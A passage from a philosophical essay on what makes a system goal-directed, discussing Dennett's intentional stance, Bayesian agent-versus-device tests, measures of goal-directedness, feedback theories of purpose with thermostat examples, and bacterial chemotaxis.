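There is a loophole, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible account is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, but admit that there is no agreed definition of a reasonable one. I think the loophole matters little here, since anyone who designed a language to favour one account of Romeo would be assuming that account from the start.

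They conclude that people who agree about what others want must share assumptions that go beyond observation and a preference for simplicity. They call these normative assumptions. One example might be that people are usually not perfectly bad at getting what they want.

Armstrong and Mindermann assumed that a person has goals and asked which ones. The third pair in the list bears on whether a thing has goals at all, because it effectively describes a mere mechanism. It specifies what the system does, then adds a goal that makes no difference. If we judge descriptions only by their length, and ignore how long it takes to compute anything from them, one that uses goals to explain behaviour can never be much shorter than this one. We need some other criterion to favour goals.

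### Dennett's three stances

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use its physical make-up and the laws of nature, as a cook does in predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, we assume that it will do what it was designed to do. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains springs or silicon chips. If the clock is broken or filled with liquid helium, the design stance no longer works and we have to return to the physical stance.

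When we take the intentional stance, we treat a thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to want, and what it ought to believe given where it is and what it has been exposed to. Then we predict that it will do whatever furthers those desires, given those beliefs. We can rarely predict a chess player's exact move this way, but we can usually narrow the many legal moves down to about half a dozen reasonable ones.

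Dennett claims that any system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance is a believer in the fullest sense. He saw that this claim risks being trivial. The lectern he was speaking from could be treated as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, which correctly predicts that it will stay put. Dennett answers that this gives us no new predictive power, because we already knew what the lectern would do and tailored the beliefs and desires to fit. The same answer works against the reward function *R*, since nobody can write it down without first knowing everything the system does.

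Dennett's example of lightning is harder. An electrician protecting his water pump explained that lightning always wants to find the best way to the ground, but sometimes gets tricked into taking a second-best path, so you can protect the pump by making a better path more obvious. This is good advice, and someone who knew little physics could use it to predict where lightning will strike. Dennett doesn't disqualify lightning. He says the strategy works at least a little even in the worst cases, and that it would be a Sisyphean labour to try to separate the things that really have beliefs from those we merely find it handy to treat that way.

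Dennett's requirement that behaviour be "voluminously" predictable helps separate real goals from those we read into behaviour. If we suppose that lightning wants to reach the ground, we can predict roughly where it will go and almost nothing else about it. If we suppose that a frog trapped under a jar wants air, we can predict that it will swim down as well as up, surface outside the rim, and stop trying once it gets there. For Dennett this is a difference of degree, so lightning is a very poor case of a believer. Jonathan Bennett drew a firmer line, allowing us to attribute wants only where doing so unifies behaviour that no single mechanical description unifies.

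### A fact or a convenience?

The intentional stance is useful to us partly because we can't predict most behaviour from physics. Robert Nozick asked Dennett to imagine Martians who can predict everything we do from the motions of our particles. They would no more need the stance to predict us than an engineer needs it to predict a simple thermostat. If the usefulness of the stance is what makes something a believer, it seems that we would be believers for one another but not for the Martians, and agency would be a convenience for observers who can't make the physical predictions.

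Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing a pattern that is really there. They could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares of General Motors by telephone, yet not see that countless other movements, and even other brokers, could have placed the same order with the same effect on the market.

Dennett also imagined a prediction contest between a human and a Martian. Mrs Gardner answers her telephone, asks whether the caller is coming home early and bringing the boss to dinner, and requests a bottle of wine. The human predicts that within an hour a car will stop on the drive and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian can make the same prediction only by calculating a huge number of interactions, including the braking that prevents a collision five miles away. The human's success would look like magic to him. Dennett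 says we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but whether it would succeed is an objective matter.

Ten years later, Dennett (1991) proposed a test of when a pattern is real in *Real Patterns*. He printed frames of 900 dots, in ten rows that alternate between ten black dots and ten white ones, and added different amounts of random noise. Sending a frame by listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. If there is little noise, describing the stripes and listing the exceptions takes fewer bits. With more noise, the list of exceptions grows until describing the stripes saves nothing. By Dennett's test, a pattern exists in some data if there is a description of the data more efficient than the dot-by-dot list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

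That last clause is his better answer to Nozick. A shorter description of the stockbroker exists even though the Martians don't need it. On this view, beliefs and desires belong to a compressed description of behaviour that leaves out some noise.

Dennett called his position mild realism and placed it in the middle of a scale of realism about beliefs. Jerry Fodor, at one end, thought the pattern we pick out when we attribute beliefs must ultimately be a pattern of structures in the brain. Richard Rorty thought the pattern was only in the eyes of the beholders, and Paul Churchland denied that there are beliefs at all. Dennett had compared beliefs to centres of gravity. Peter Smith objected that centres of gravity are useful fictions, whereas Dennett wanted his patterns to be real. Fred Dretske made the opposite objection, that centres of gravity are perfectly real.

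Even if we accept Dennett's test, passing it isn't enough to establish agency. The filings pass it too, because "each one moves towards the magnet until something stops it" is much shorter than a list of their positions. To support attributing agency, a description in terms of goals has to do better than the best description that leaves them out, not just better than a list like the dot-by-dot one in Dennett's example.

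Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* that if we infer agency only from outward behaviour, behaviour becomes the working definition of agency, and we can no longer tell an agent from a good mimic. Outward results can also hide ability, as when the best poker player at the table loses because of bad cards. These objections count strongly against Dennett's view that successful prediction is all there is to being a believer. They count less against using prediction as evidence, much as the obstacle test could still serve as evidence after Okasha's reply to Nagel.

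### Agents against devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice between stances into a calculation. A device hypothesis states directly how a system responds to each input. An agent hypothesis states a goal and assumes that the system usually takes one of the best available actions for reaching it. There are many hypotheses of each kind, so Orseau and colleagues give each one a weight in advance and take an average. Let *A* be the average probability that the agent hypotheses gave to what the system did, and *D* the average for the device hypotheses. If the two kinds start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives:

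P(agent | behaviour) = *A* / (*A* + *D*)

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under the agent hypotheses, the triangle was heading for one of the balloons. Under the device hypotheses, it responded only to the square in front of it and its own last move, which still allows over a hundred trillion devices. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its moves were about 940 times as probable under the agent hypotheses as under the device hypotheses. The agent hypotheses also fit better when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon it could have reached in 36, because that balloon was so hard to get to. When the triangle ran in circles, the device hypotheses fit much better.

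The rule-based explanations also won when the triangle followed the walls. Orseau and colleagues remark that a simple rule about turning when there is a wall ahead explains everything the triangle does, though one is tempted to say that it wants to avoid walls. This is plausible, but their calculation didn't test the rule against a goal of avoiding walls, since all four goals it included were balloons.

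Two other trials show that the result depends heavily on which hypotheses the observer includes. In one, the triangle seemed to set off for one balloon and then change its mind. Treating it as a device explained this much better than treating it as an agent with a single fixed goal, but treating it as an agent that occasionally switches goals explained it far better than either. In the other, the triangle moved at random for 100 steps, and the calculation gave a 92% probability that it was a device. Both kinds of hypothesis had predicted its moves slightly worse than blind guessing would have, so the 92% means only that the device hypotheses did better than the agent hypotheses.

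In an example with invented numbers, a rat passes ten junctions in a maze, each with four exits, and takes the exit that leads to some cheese every time. The probability of each choice is 0.9 if the rat is trying to reach the cheese and 0.25 if it is choosing at random. The rat's behaviour is therefore (0.9/0.25)¹⁰, or about 366,000, times as probable on the goal hypothesis as on chance.

We should penalise the goal hypothesis for being more complicated than chance, since otherwise a goal tailored to the behaviour would always win. Suppose it takes fifteen more yes-or-no choices to specify. We then treat it as 2¹⁵, or 32,768, times less likely than chance before looking at the behaviour. This reduces the seemingly overwhelming odds in its favour to about 11 to 1.

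Suppose someone proposes a mechanism by which the rat simply takes whichever exit smells most strongly of cheese. This rule gave each of the rat's choices a probability of 0.95, and it takes only ten extra yes-or-no decisions to specify.

| Hypothesis | Probability of each choice | Support from ten choices, relative to chance | Starting penalty | Final odds against chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.25 | 1 | none | 1 to 1 |
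| Trying to reach the cheese | 0.9 | 366,000 | 1 in 32,768 | 11 to 1 |
| Following the strongest smell | 0.95 | 628,000 | 1 in 1,024 | 613 to 1 |

The rat hasn't done anything different, but the device hypothesis is now about 55 times as probable as the goal hypothesis. Ten more junctions like these would increase that ratio. As with Collett's double fence, we need a case where the two hypotheses predict different choices. Suppose that at the next junction the strongest smell comes through a grating at a dead end, and that the rat has had a chance to learn this. Under the device hypothesis, the rat takes the dead end with probability 0.95, and the other three exits share the remaining 0.05. If the rat takes the exit that leads to the cheese, that choice is 54 times as probable under the goal hypothesis, so the two hypotheses become about equally probable. A second such choice makes the goal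 hypothesis more than 50 times as probable as the device hypothesis.

All of this assumes that we can distinguish agents from devices. If the devices include every possible computer program, some will take a goal and calculate how to reach it. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that describing an agent as a device then makes the description longer by only a fixed amount, the length of the program that does the calculating. Armstrong and Mindermann found a similar difficulty with simplicity. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising programs for running time as well as length, but they add that the penalty on devices may then be so heavy that everything looks like an agent, unless agents are given an extra penalty too.

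### Measuring the gain over chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how far a system is goal-directed, and so they compare a goal only with chance. Their example is a mouse with cheese to its left or right. If the mouse wants the cheese, we still don't know how good it is at getting it. For each level of success, they take the most random behaviour that would achieve that level, so that the prediction assumes nothing about the mouse except its goal and its competence. They then pick the level that predicts the mouse best. If *p* is the probability that this prediction gives to a choice, and *n* is the number of options, the score is the average of

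ln *p* − ln(1/*n*),

added up over all the choices that the system makes. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. One that always goes towards it scores 0.69, the most possible for a single choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores 0.

A goal gets a low score if it is easy to achieve. MacDermott and colleagues programmed a simulated agent to reach a goal area at the edge of a small grid, and then enlarged the area. The agent's score for that goal fell even though it still behaved perfectly, because more of the possible behaviours would now have done well. They also searched for the goal that best fitted the agent's behaviour. The score for that goal stayed high because the agent always went to the nearest part of the area, so it looked strongly directed at that part.

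MacDermott and colleagues concede that if we score a system on its own actions, anything that behaves predictably gets full marks. They avoid this by requiring the observer to define the goal over something else, such as where the mouse ends up. This excludes the trivial reward function *R*, but it also excludes the dancer, whose goal is the movement itself. The measure also still scores avoidance as highly as pursuit, since a mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets 0.69, the same as one that always runs towards it. They mention that adding a minus sign for worse-than-random performance would fix this, which amounts to adopting one of Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions.

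The comparison with chance is the bigger limitation for telling agents from mere mechanisms. A mouse that always keeps to the left-hand wall will get the maximum score for seeking cheese in any maze where that wall leads to it. MacDermott and colleagues recognise that a goal may fit behaviour in one set of conditions only because it correlates with something else, and they suggest that changing the conditions could reveal this. Their score is best read as the strength of the case for a goal before considering whether a mere mechanism could explain the same behaviour.

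Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such score can be objective. Some of their objections use cases like a stone that craves cheese. The stone can't move, so whatever it does is the best it can do to get cheese. MacDermott and colleagues give a score of 0 to any system that cannot affect the goal, and Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this may answer the stone case. They also object that a score of 0 doesn't prove that a system has no goal, but MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this themselves.

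Their objection about detail is more serious. A mouse running through a maze could be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or anything that will stop it being hungry. It could want cheese to eat now, or it could want the cheese even if it had to wait until tomorrow to eat it. These are all different goals, but most of them predict the same run through the maze.

Experiments can settle some of these questions. *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo, 2023) reports that three-month-olds who saw someone reach for the same object wherever it was took the object to be the goal, while those who saw reaches to the same place whatever was there took the place to be the goal. A researcher can move the cheese in the same way and see whether the mouse follows it. There will always be finer distinctions that nobody has tested, and some questions may have no answer, because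 nothing about the mouse determines whether its goal is cheddar or cheese in general. This doesn't show that the mouse has no goal, just as being unsure where a mountain ends doesn't show that there is no mountain.

### Frames of reference

Abel and colleagues go further and argue that whether something is an agent at all depends on a frame of reference. They start from four conditions, taken largely from Barandiaran and colleagues, and argue that an observer must make a choice before applying each one.

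The first condition is that an agent has a boundary. If a person feels her way with a stick, we can count the stick as part of her or part of her surroundings. The second is that it is the source of its own actions. A bird is the source of its wingbeats in a way that a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball isn't the source of its fall, but to draw this distinction in general we have to choose which causes to include. The third is that it has a goal, and the triviality problem means we need a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful. The fourth is that it adapts. A system that always responds to the same input in the same way might count as adaptive, because its output changes with its input, or as fixed, because its rule never changes.

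Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal definition of a frame, and a proof, to future work. Kagan and colleagues object that it would make agency a property of a perspective rather than of the system, and so not an objective feature of anything.

That objection seems too quick. The speed of a train depends on whether we measure it against the ground or another train, but once we have chosen, the answer is not up to us. Agency could likewise be relative and still be a matter of fact. I find it harder to accept Abel and colleagues' claim that the choice of frame is arbitrary. They show that we need some principle for picking out meaningful goals, but not that every principle is equally good. They suggest that we might choose frames by how well those frames predict or explain. In one frame, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has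 the goal of doing so, but that frame predicts nothing more than we could predict by saying that the thermostat is stuck.

Even after we discard useless frames, some cases are hard to decide. Orseau and colleagues point out that "start heating if the room is too cold" and "keep the room close to the set temperature" are about equally simple descriptions of a working thermostat. They also predict the same behaviour in ordinary conditions, so watching the thermostat for longer won't help us choose between them.

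## Whether sensing and correcting are enough

A working thermostat, unlike a stuck one, senses the temperature of the room and acts to correct it. Some people think this is all it takes to pursue a goal. If they are right, it hardly matters how we describe the thermostat, because anything that turns on the heating whenever the room is too cold has a warm room as its goal.

### Purpose as negative feedback

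The classic case for this view is *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), in which the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow set out to make purpose respectable in science. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it.

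Rosenblueth and colleagues define behaviour as any change in a thing relative to its surroundings. The behaviour is active if the thing supplies the energy itself, and passive if the energy comes from whatever is acting on it, as with a thrown stone. This already seems to exclude James's filings from active behaviour, since the magnet's field moves them. Active behaviour is purposeful if we can interpret it as directed at a goal. They define a goal as a final condition in which the thing reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with some other object or event.

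They admitted that "may be interpreted" is vague, but thought that purpose is a physiological fact in our own case. When we decide to drink from a glass of water, we choose to bring it to our mouth, and the muscle movements follow automatically. They also denied that every machine has a purpose. A clock serves its owner's purposes but doesn't move towards a final condition. A target-seeking torpedo does, so they called it intrinsically purposeful.

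Unlike the clock, the torpedo has negative feedback, in which the measured gap between the present state and a target drives a change that shrinks the gap. *The Engineering of Purpose* gives the cistern of a flush toilet as a simple example. As the water falls, a float falls with it and opens a valve, and the incoming water lifts the float until the valve closes. In positive feedback, a change makes itself bigger, as when a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker and the sound builds to a howl.

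This account removes the old worry that a goal would have to act backwards in time, because the torpedo's current distance from the ship is what turns its rudder. James's solution was that the frog already has an idea of the air, but Rosenblueth and colleagues did not appeal to ideas.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" supports the comparison between machines and people by describing a fault they share. If a machine that chases a moving light corrects too strongly, it overshoots, overcorrects the other way, and swings more and more widely until it misses the light. Patients with damage to the cerebellum do something very similar when they lift a glass of water. Their hands are steady at rest but swing further and further as the glass approaches the mouth, and the water spills. This is reasonable evidence that people control some of their movements by feedback, though it doesn't show that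 having a purpose consists in being controlled that way.

The paper is also inconsistent about whether purpose requires correction. It states that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, but then describes a snake's strike at a frog as purposeful behaviour without feedback, because the strike is too fast for anything the snake sees during it to change the movement. The two claims are compatible if signals from the goal need only arrive at some point, perhaps before the movement starts. But then the snake acts with purpose by sensing its goal, without ever correcting its course, so correction isn't necessary for purpose.

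Similar ideas had been around at Harvard for decades. *Organisms as Agents* (Nahas, 2025) describes an imaginary creature that the philosopher and psychologist Edwin Holt invented in 1915. It has a light-sensitive spot on one side and a fin on the other. Light on the spot makes the fin flap, which turns the creature. With a second spot and fin mirroring the first pair, each side corrects the other and the creature swims towards the light. Holt thought that the behaviour of this two-finned creature refers to something in its environment. But Ralph Barton Perry, who had himself compared purpose with a thermostat, held that true purposiveness requires a capacity to learn.

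### What a heater can hold constant

Not all feedback produces a fixed end. Suppose a room loses 0.1 kilowatts of heat for each degree it is warmer than the outside air. It is 5°C outside, and someone sets the heater to 20°C. Keeping the room at 20°C would take 0.1 × 15 = 1.5 kilowatts.

Under proportional control, the heater's power is proportional to the error, which is the gap between the target and the present temperature. Say it gives 0.4 kilowatts for each degree of error. If *T* is the temperature of the room, it stops changing when the heat coming in equals the heat going out:

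0.4(20 − *T*) = 0.1(*T* − 5)

This gives *T* = 17. The room settles three degrees below the target, where the heater's 1.2 kilowatts match the heat the room loses. It can't stay at 20°C, because there would then be no error and the heater would be off. A stronger response reduces the error, to one degree at 1.4 kilowatts per degree and half a degree at 2.9, but no setting eliminates it. If the heater takes time to respond, a very strong setting can also make the temperature swing up and down, like the machine that keeps overshooting the light.

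Integral control works differently. The controller keeps raising the power for as long as the room is too cold, and keeps lowering it for as long as the room is too hot. If *u* is the power and *k* is a positive constant, then:

d*u*/d*t* = *k*(20 − *T*)

The power at any moment therefore depends on the accumulated error. The room can settle only when *u* stops changing, which happens only when *T* = 20. The outside temperature doesn't appear in this equation, so the room returns to 20°C in any constant weather.

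| Temperature outside | Room under proportional control | Heater's power | Room under integral control | Heater's power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15°C | 19°C | 0.4 kW | 20°C | 0.5 kW |
| 5°C | 17°C | 1.2 kW | 20°C | 1.5 kW |
| −5°C | 15°C | 2.0 kW | 20°C | 2.5 kW |

Even this has limits. If the heater can produce only 2 kilowatts, the room will get no warmer than 15°C when it is −5°C outside. If the weather gets steadily colder, the heater's power has to keep rising, and it rises only while the room is colder than the target temperature.

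Both heaters sense and correct, but only the one with integral control holds the end fixed as James's test requires. An observer who knew nothing about the dial would see the other heater's room settle at a different temperature whenever the weather changed, and might well conclude that the heater had no target. Yet both heaters have the same target, and it affects what each does at every moment.

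### Taylor's objections

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) argues that the 1943 definitions are far too broad. Under them, a perfectly still object would count as behaving if other things moved around it, since its relation to its surroundings would change. He also complains that the 1943 paper never defines "correlation". In the ordinary sense, two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relation, and it is hard to think of a process that doesn't end in one. A clock that happens to run down at midnight on New Year's Eve ends in an exact correlation with the start of the year, even though stopping then wasn't its purpose.

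Taylor's most important objection is that we can't identify the goal of an inanimate thing without tacitly relying on human purposes. When a torpedo reaches a ship, it makes a loud noise, destroys itself and sinks the ship. Of these effects, we call sinking the ship its goal, and an obvious explanation is that we know what the navy wanted.

In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, their reply to Taylor's objections to the original paper, Rosenblueth and Wiener asked readers to imagine a car following a man along a road, clearly in order to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour if suitable sensors and controls were steering it instead of a driver. They also denied that a designer's intentions determine a machine's goal, since someone could design a weapon that turned out, against the designer's wishes, to be organised to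 kill innocent people.

The weapon is a good answer to the objection about human purposes, at least if we can tell from its behaviour what it is organised to do. The car is less convincing. The man should run whether a driver or a mechanism is steering it, but a driver who has mistaken him for somebody else might brake on seeing his face. To predict that, we need to know who the driver thinks the man is. A mechanism that follows any man-shaped object would behave the same way until that moment, but it would not brake.

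Taylor himself held that purposeful behaviour requires a desire for something that has not yet happened and a belief that the behaviour will help to bring it about. He used both words broadly. In his sense, a man whose chair collapses under him had believed that it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it. Taylor's condition is therefore less demanding than it sounds, and quite close to Pettit's.

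### The empty mousehole

Cases of failure cause more trouble for the feedback account. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, discusses two problems that the philosopher Israel Scheffler raised about such cases in 1963. A cat crouching in front of an empty mousehole is surely waiting for a mouse, but it can't be receiving signals from a mouse that isn't there, and it will never reach any correlation with one.

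A thermostat doesn't have this problem, because its target is a setting in the device and not an object in the room. We could likewise say that the cat's goal is somewhere in the cat. But then we have to work out what the goal is, and Scheffler's other problem is that the same behaviour fits several goals, as with the mouse running towards the cheese. The cat could be waiting for a mouse or a bird, and it hasn't caught anything we could use as evidence.

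The thermostat does have this second problem. Suppose the dial is set to 20°C, the sensor reads two degrees too high, and integral control holds the room at 18°C. We could say that the device is trying to keep the room at 20°C and failing, that it is trying to keep the room at 18°C and succeeding, or that it is only trying to keep its own sensor reading at 20°C. Each account predicts the same behaviour. We prefer the first because we know what thermostats are for, which is what Taylor complained about.

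A natural response, which Tugby traces to Andrew Woodfield among others, is to consider what the system would have done. If a mouse had come out, the cat would have chased it and kept chasing it around the furniture. This helps a good deal, but a cat that would also have pounced on a bird may be waiting for any small prey rather than a mouse in particular.

It is less clear that we can define a goal by what the system would do. While the cat waits, its goal is to catch a mouse, even though it would flee if a mouse came out with a dog close behind. We could add "provided that nothing interferes", but if interference means anything that prevents the cat from pursuing its goal, the definition is circular. Tugby compares this with attempts to define fragility by what would happen to something if it were struck. A glass packed in thick foam wouldn't break, but it is still fragile. He suggests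 that we might do better to treat goal-directedness as a real property that explains what a system would do and can't be reduced to a list of such facts. Even if that is right, the list is still our best evidence of what the goal is.

### Three verdicts on the thermostat

Dennett is willing to say that a thermostat turns off the boiler when it comes to believe that the room has reached the desired temperature. He puts it at the bottom of a scale, since it has at most a handful of beliefs and they are barely about anything. With different connections, the same device could control the water level in a tank, so nothing about its inner workings is specific to heat. If we gave it more ways to sense and warm the room, fewer such reinterpretations would fit. Dennett thinks we could keep adding to it until it clearly represented the world, without there being any moment at which it began to.

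Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, accepts that this is a matter of degree but thinks thermostats don't qualify at all. He asks why we should ever explain behaviour by wants and thoughts when a deeper and more precise chemical explanation exists. His answer is that an explanation by wants can group together episodes that have nothing else in common. He allows such explanations only where they do this, a requirement he calls the unity condition. He doesn't think that ignorance of the chemistry is enough to justify them, and he rejects the idea that we can adopt whatever stance we like.

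A sea creature might wave its tentacles and bring them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. This usually gets it food. But a single kind of stimulus triggers a single kind of movement, and that fully explains the behavior without attributing a desire for food to the creature.

An animal might get food in many ways. It might respond to a rustle in the grass, a smell on the wind or a half-open bin. No one sight, sound or smell is present every time, and the best single description of these situations is that in each of them the animal can do something that will bring it food. The animal might then dig, chase, or sit and wait. These movements share no muscular pattern, but each is a way of getting food. We need the notion of getting food to say when the animal acts and what it does, so we may also use it to explain why. Bennett notes that we can then predict "It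 will go after that rabbit somehow", which we could not do from an account of one muscle after another.

He refines the condition to allow for mistakes. An animal that lunges at a brown paper bag can't get food from it. But given the animal's eyesight, the situation resembles others in which there was a rabbit, and lunging would probably have worked in those. So the condition requires only that the animal do what would probably get it food in situations that look similar to the animal.

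The thermostat fails on both input and output. Snow, an open window or a dead fire can each make a room cold, but they all affect the thermostat in the same way, by cooling its sensor, and it always responds by closing the same switch. The heater under integral control is no different. It can cope with any constant weather because it doesn't have to distinguish one kind of weather from another.

### Would more mechanisms help?

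Pettit also excludes the thermostat, because a single simple mechanism produces all of its behaviour. It lacks what he calls variable realisation, which means that different mechanisms can produce the same pattern of purposeful behaviour. This condition is close to Bennett's, but it concerns what is inside the system more than how we describe what the system does.

Suppose a thermostat has three different sensors (a metal strip, a column of mercury and an electronic chip), each connected to its own heater. The room will stay warm even if two of the three sensor-heater pairs break down. Several mechanisms can now produce the same result, but it would be strange if adding backups had turned the thermostat into an agent.

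In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau describes a pendulum that returns to rest after every push but has no more of a goal than the ball in the bowl. One suggestion was that a system with a goal must have at least two independent restoring forces. Bedau responds by imagining a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath. Gravity and magnetism both bring it back to rest, but it still has no goal. He concludes that no condition of this kind will work, because the approach tries to define goals without mentioning value. A defender of variable realisation could answer that the magnet is always pulling, whereas a backup heater may take over only when the main one fails. But a hospital generator also works this way, and it needs only one more switch.

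A thermostat with many ways to warm a room is a better candidate for agency. When the room is cold, it might light the boiler, close the windows, or open them if the air outside is warmer. If the boiler has run out of oil, it tries the electric fire, and if a fuse has blown, it draws the curtains. Its movements have little in common except that each is a way to warm this room at this moment. This partly satisfies Bennett's condition on outputs, but perhaps not enough, since he has suggested that even two or three mechanical rules may be preferable to a single explanation by goal. We should probably stick to the rules if there are only three. But if there are three hundred, and the thermostat finds new combinations for situations nobody planned for, we begin to learn something from "it will warm the room somehow" that we can't learn from the rules.

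It helps here that the device suits its means to the circumstances, which may not require a variety of mechanisms. A chess program can choose every move by one procedure, working out what might follow from each option and picking the best. In one sense it uses a single mechanism, but we couldn't state any pattern in its moves on the board without mentioning threats, defences and winning. If variable realisation excludes the chess program, it is too strict. If it doesn't, because the procedure isn't simple enough, we need a measure of simplicity, and the length of the program may be the wrong one.

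Pettit has another reason for exclusion. He rules out the sunflower because it copes with too narrow a range of changes, and the botany supports him. A young sunflower turns because one side of its stem grows faster than the other, and at night it swings back to face east before sunrise. In 2016 Hagop Atamian and colleagues reported that an internal clock governs much of this movement. When they moved an artificial light across the plants on a 30-hour cycle instead of a 24-hour one, the plants could no longer follow it properly.

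In 1943, though, Rosenblueth and colleagues ranked purposeful behaviour by how far it anticipates its target. They put an amoeba, which only follows the source it is reacting to, below a cat, which runs to where the mouse is going to be. A sunflower that faces east before dawn seems to belong nearer the cat. So anticipation doesn't make up for a lack of range, at least when a clock can produce the anticipation.

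Range is hard to measure, however. The heater under integral control copes with infinitely many outside temperatures, while Pettit's table-top robot copes with only a few sizes and shapes of bottle. But the robot's situations differ in several ways at once and call for different movements. That is a reason to rank it above the heater, but it doesn't establish how many differences agency requires.

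### A bacterium that looks for food

*Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, is a hard case because it does more than a thermostat and much less than a frog. It is about two thousandths of a millimetre long and swims by turning several long filaments. When they all turn anticlockwise, they form a bundle and push the cell forward in a fairly straight run of about a second. When some of them turn clockwise, the bundle separates and the cell tumbles for about a tenth of a second, which leaves it facing a roughly random direction.

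The cell moves towards food without steering, by tumbling less often when conditions are improving. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it swims along a line at 20 micrometres a second, and that its runs last an average of 1.5 seconds towards the food and 1 second away from it. An average run in each direction then takes it 30 micrometres forwards and 20 back, a gain of 10 micrometres, or about five times its length.

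To do this, it has to detect whether conditions are improving. It is too small to compare the concentrations at its two ends reliably, so it compares the concentration over roughly the last second with that over the three seconds before, which requires a short memory.

The memory is chemical. Receptors on the cell's surface control an enzyme whose activity makes the cell tumble. When an attractant such as the amino acid aspartate binds to the receptors, the activity drops and the cell keeps running. Meanwhile, one enzyme adds small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to the receptors at a steady rate, and another removes them, but only from receptors that are active. The tags raise the activity. If *m* is the level of tagging, *A* is the activity, and *r* and *b* are constants, a simplified version is:

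d*m*/d*t* = *r* − *bA*

The tagging stops changing only when *A* = *r*/*b*. If *r* is 1 and *b* is 2, the resting activity is 0.5. If a dose of aspartate then cuts the activity to 0.2, tags start to accumulate at a rate of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, which pushes the activity up until it is 0.5 again. The equation doesn't include the amount of aspartate, so the cell ends up tumbling exactly as often as before, whatever the dose. Biologists call this exact adaptation. It lets the cell respond to the next change whether aspartate is scarce or plentiful.

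This works like the heater under integral control, with tags in place of power and aspartate in place of cold weather. In 2000, Tau-Mu Yi and colleagues showed that a leading model of the bacterium's adaptation contains integral feedback, and argued that a system needs some form of it to adapt exactly despite variations in its own parts.

If a goal is whatever negative feedback holds constant, then this loop's goal is a certain level of enzyme activity, and so a certain rate of tumbling, rather than food. The bacterium gets closer to food only because the loop is slow. During the few seconds before the tags catch up, the cell tumbles less than usual and swims farther toward food. If the correction were instantaneous, the cell would wander at random. So defining goals by negative feedback apparently gives the wrong goal for the bacterium.

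Fermín Fulda, who has defended bacterial agency, would look at the whole organism instead. He argues that people who credit bacteria with minds and people who regard them as machines both wrongly assume that only things with minds can be agents. On his view, an agent responds to its circumstances as opportunities for, or obstacles to, its goals, and we can observe this without finding thoughts inside it. The bacterium's slower tumbling makes sense because it helps the cell reach food, and we would miss this if we described only the enzymes.

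In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), Tyler Burge also recognises agency without a mind, a primitive kind that requires neither perception nor representation. The behaviour need only be coordinated, serve a function for the organism and come from the organism as a whole, not just from one of its subsystems. A paramecium swimming by beating its cilia qualifies, but an animal's digestion does not. By that standard, *E. coli* has a fairly good claim to agency because the whole cell swims. A thermostat has none, because nothing that happens in the room is good or bad for it. Whether a living thing's goals come from keeping itself alive is a separate question.

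However, the bacterium looks very like Bennett's sea creature. It has a wider range of inputs, with several types of receptor and responses to various amino acids and sugars as well as to oxygen, but these all feed into the same enzyme and change only how soon it tumbles. Julius Adler found in 1969 that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it can't use as food and ignores others that it can. It seems to follow a rule about its receptors, much as Collett's toads followed one about gaps, so we can predict its swimming better from its receptors than from a desire to eat. This doesn't refute Burge or Fulda, since an agent can be fooled, and evolution presumably favoured the rule because it usually leads to food.

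On Pettit's account, whether the cell is an agent depends partly on whether something in it represents its surroundings. The obvious candidate is the level of tagging, which depends on how much attractant there was a few seconds ago and affects what the cell does next. The same is true of the heater's power under integral control, which depends on how cold it has been outside. If this is enough for the tagging to represent the attractant, then the heater's power also represents the weather.

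## Checking for a representation of the environment

Whether the tagging or the heater's power represents anything depends on what counts as a representation. There are good reasons to require that an agent have representations. If a system keeps acting in ways that suit its circumstances, something in it has to vary with those circumstances, since otherwise the fit would be luck. Representations also help explain actions that don't suit the circumstances, such as the man's walk to the closed shop or the cat's wait at the empty mousehole.

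For Dennett, successfully predicting a thing's behaviour would settle whether it represents its surroundings, but realists want to find the inner state that does the representing. Shea calls a system outcome-directed if it qualifies on its behaviour alone, and goal-directed if real internal representations produce that behaviour. Realists therefore need a test to identify the representing state, and philosophers disagree about how demanding the test should be.

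### Tracking a condition and getting it wrong

Pettit's requirement is the weakest. An internal state need only vary with the system's surroundings and guide what the system does, as in his example of a table-top robot. To test for such a representation, we change the condition the state is supposed to represent and see whether the state changes too. Then we change the state alone and see whether the system's behaviour changes.

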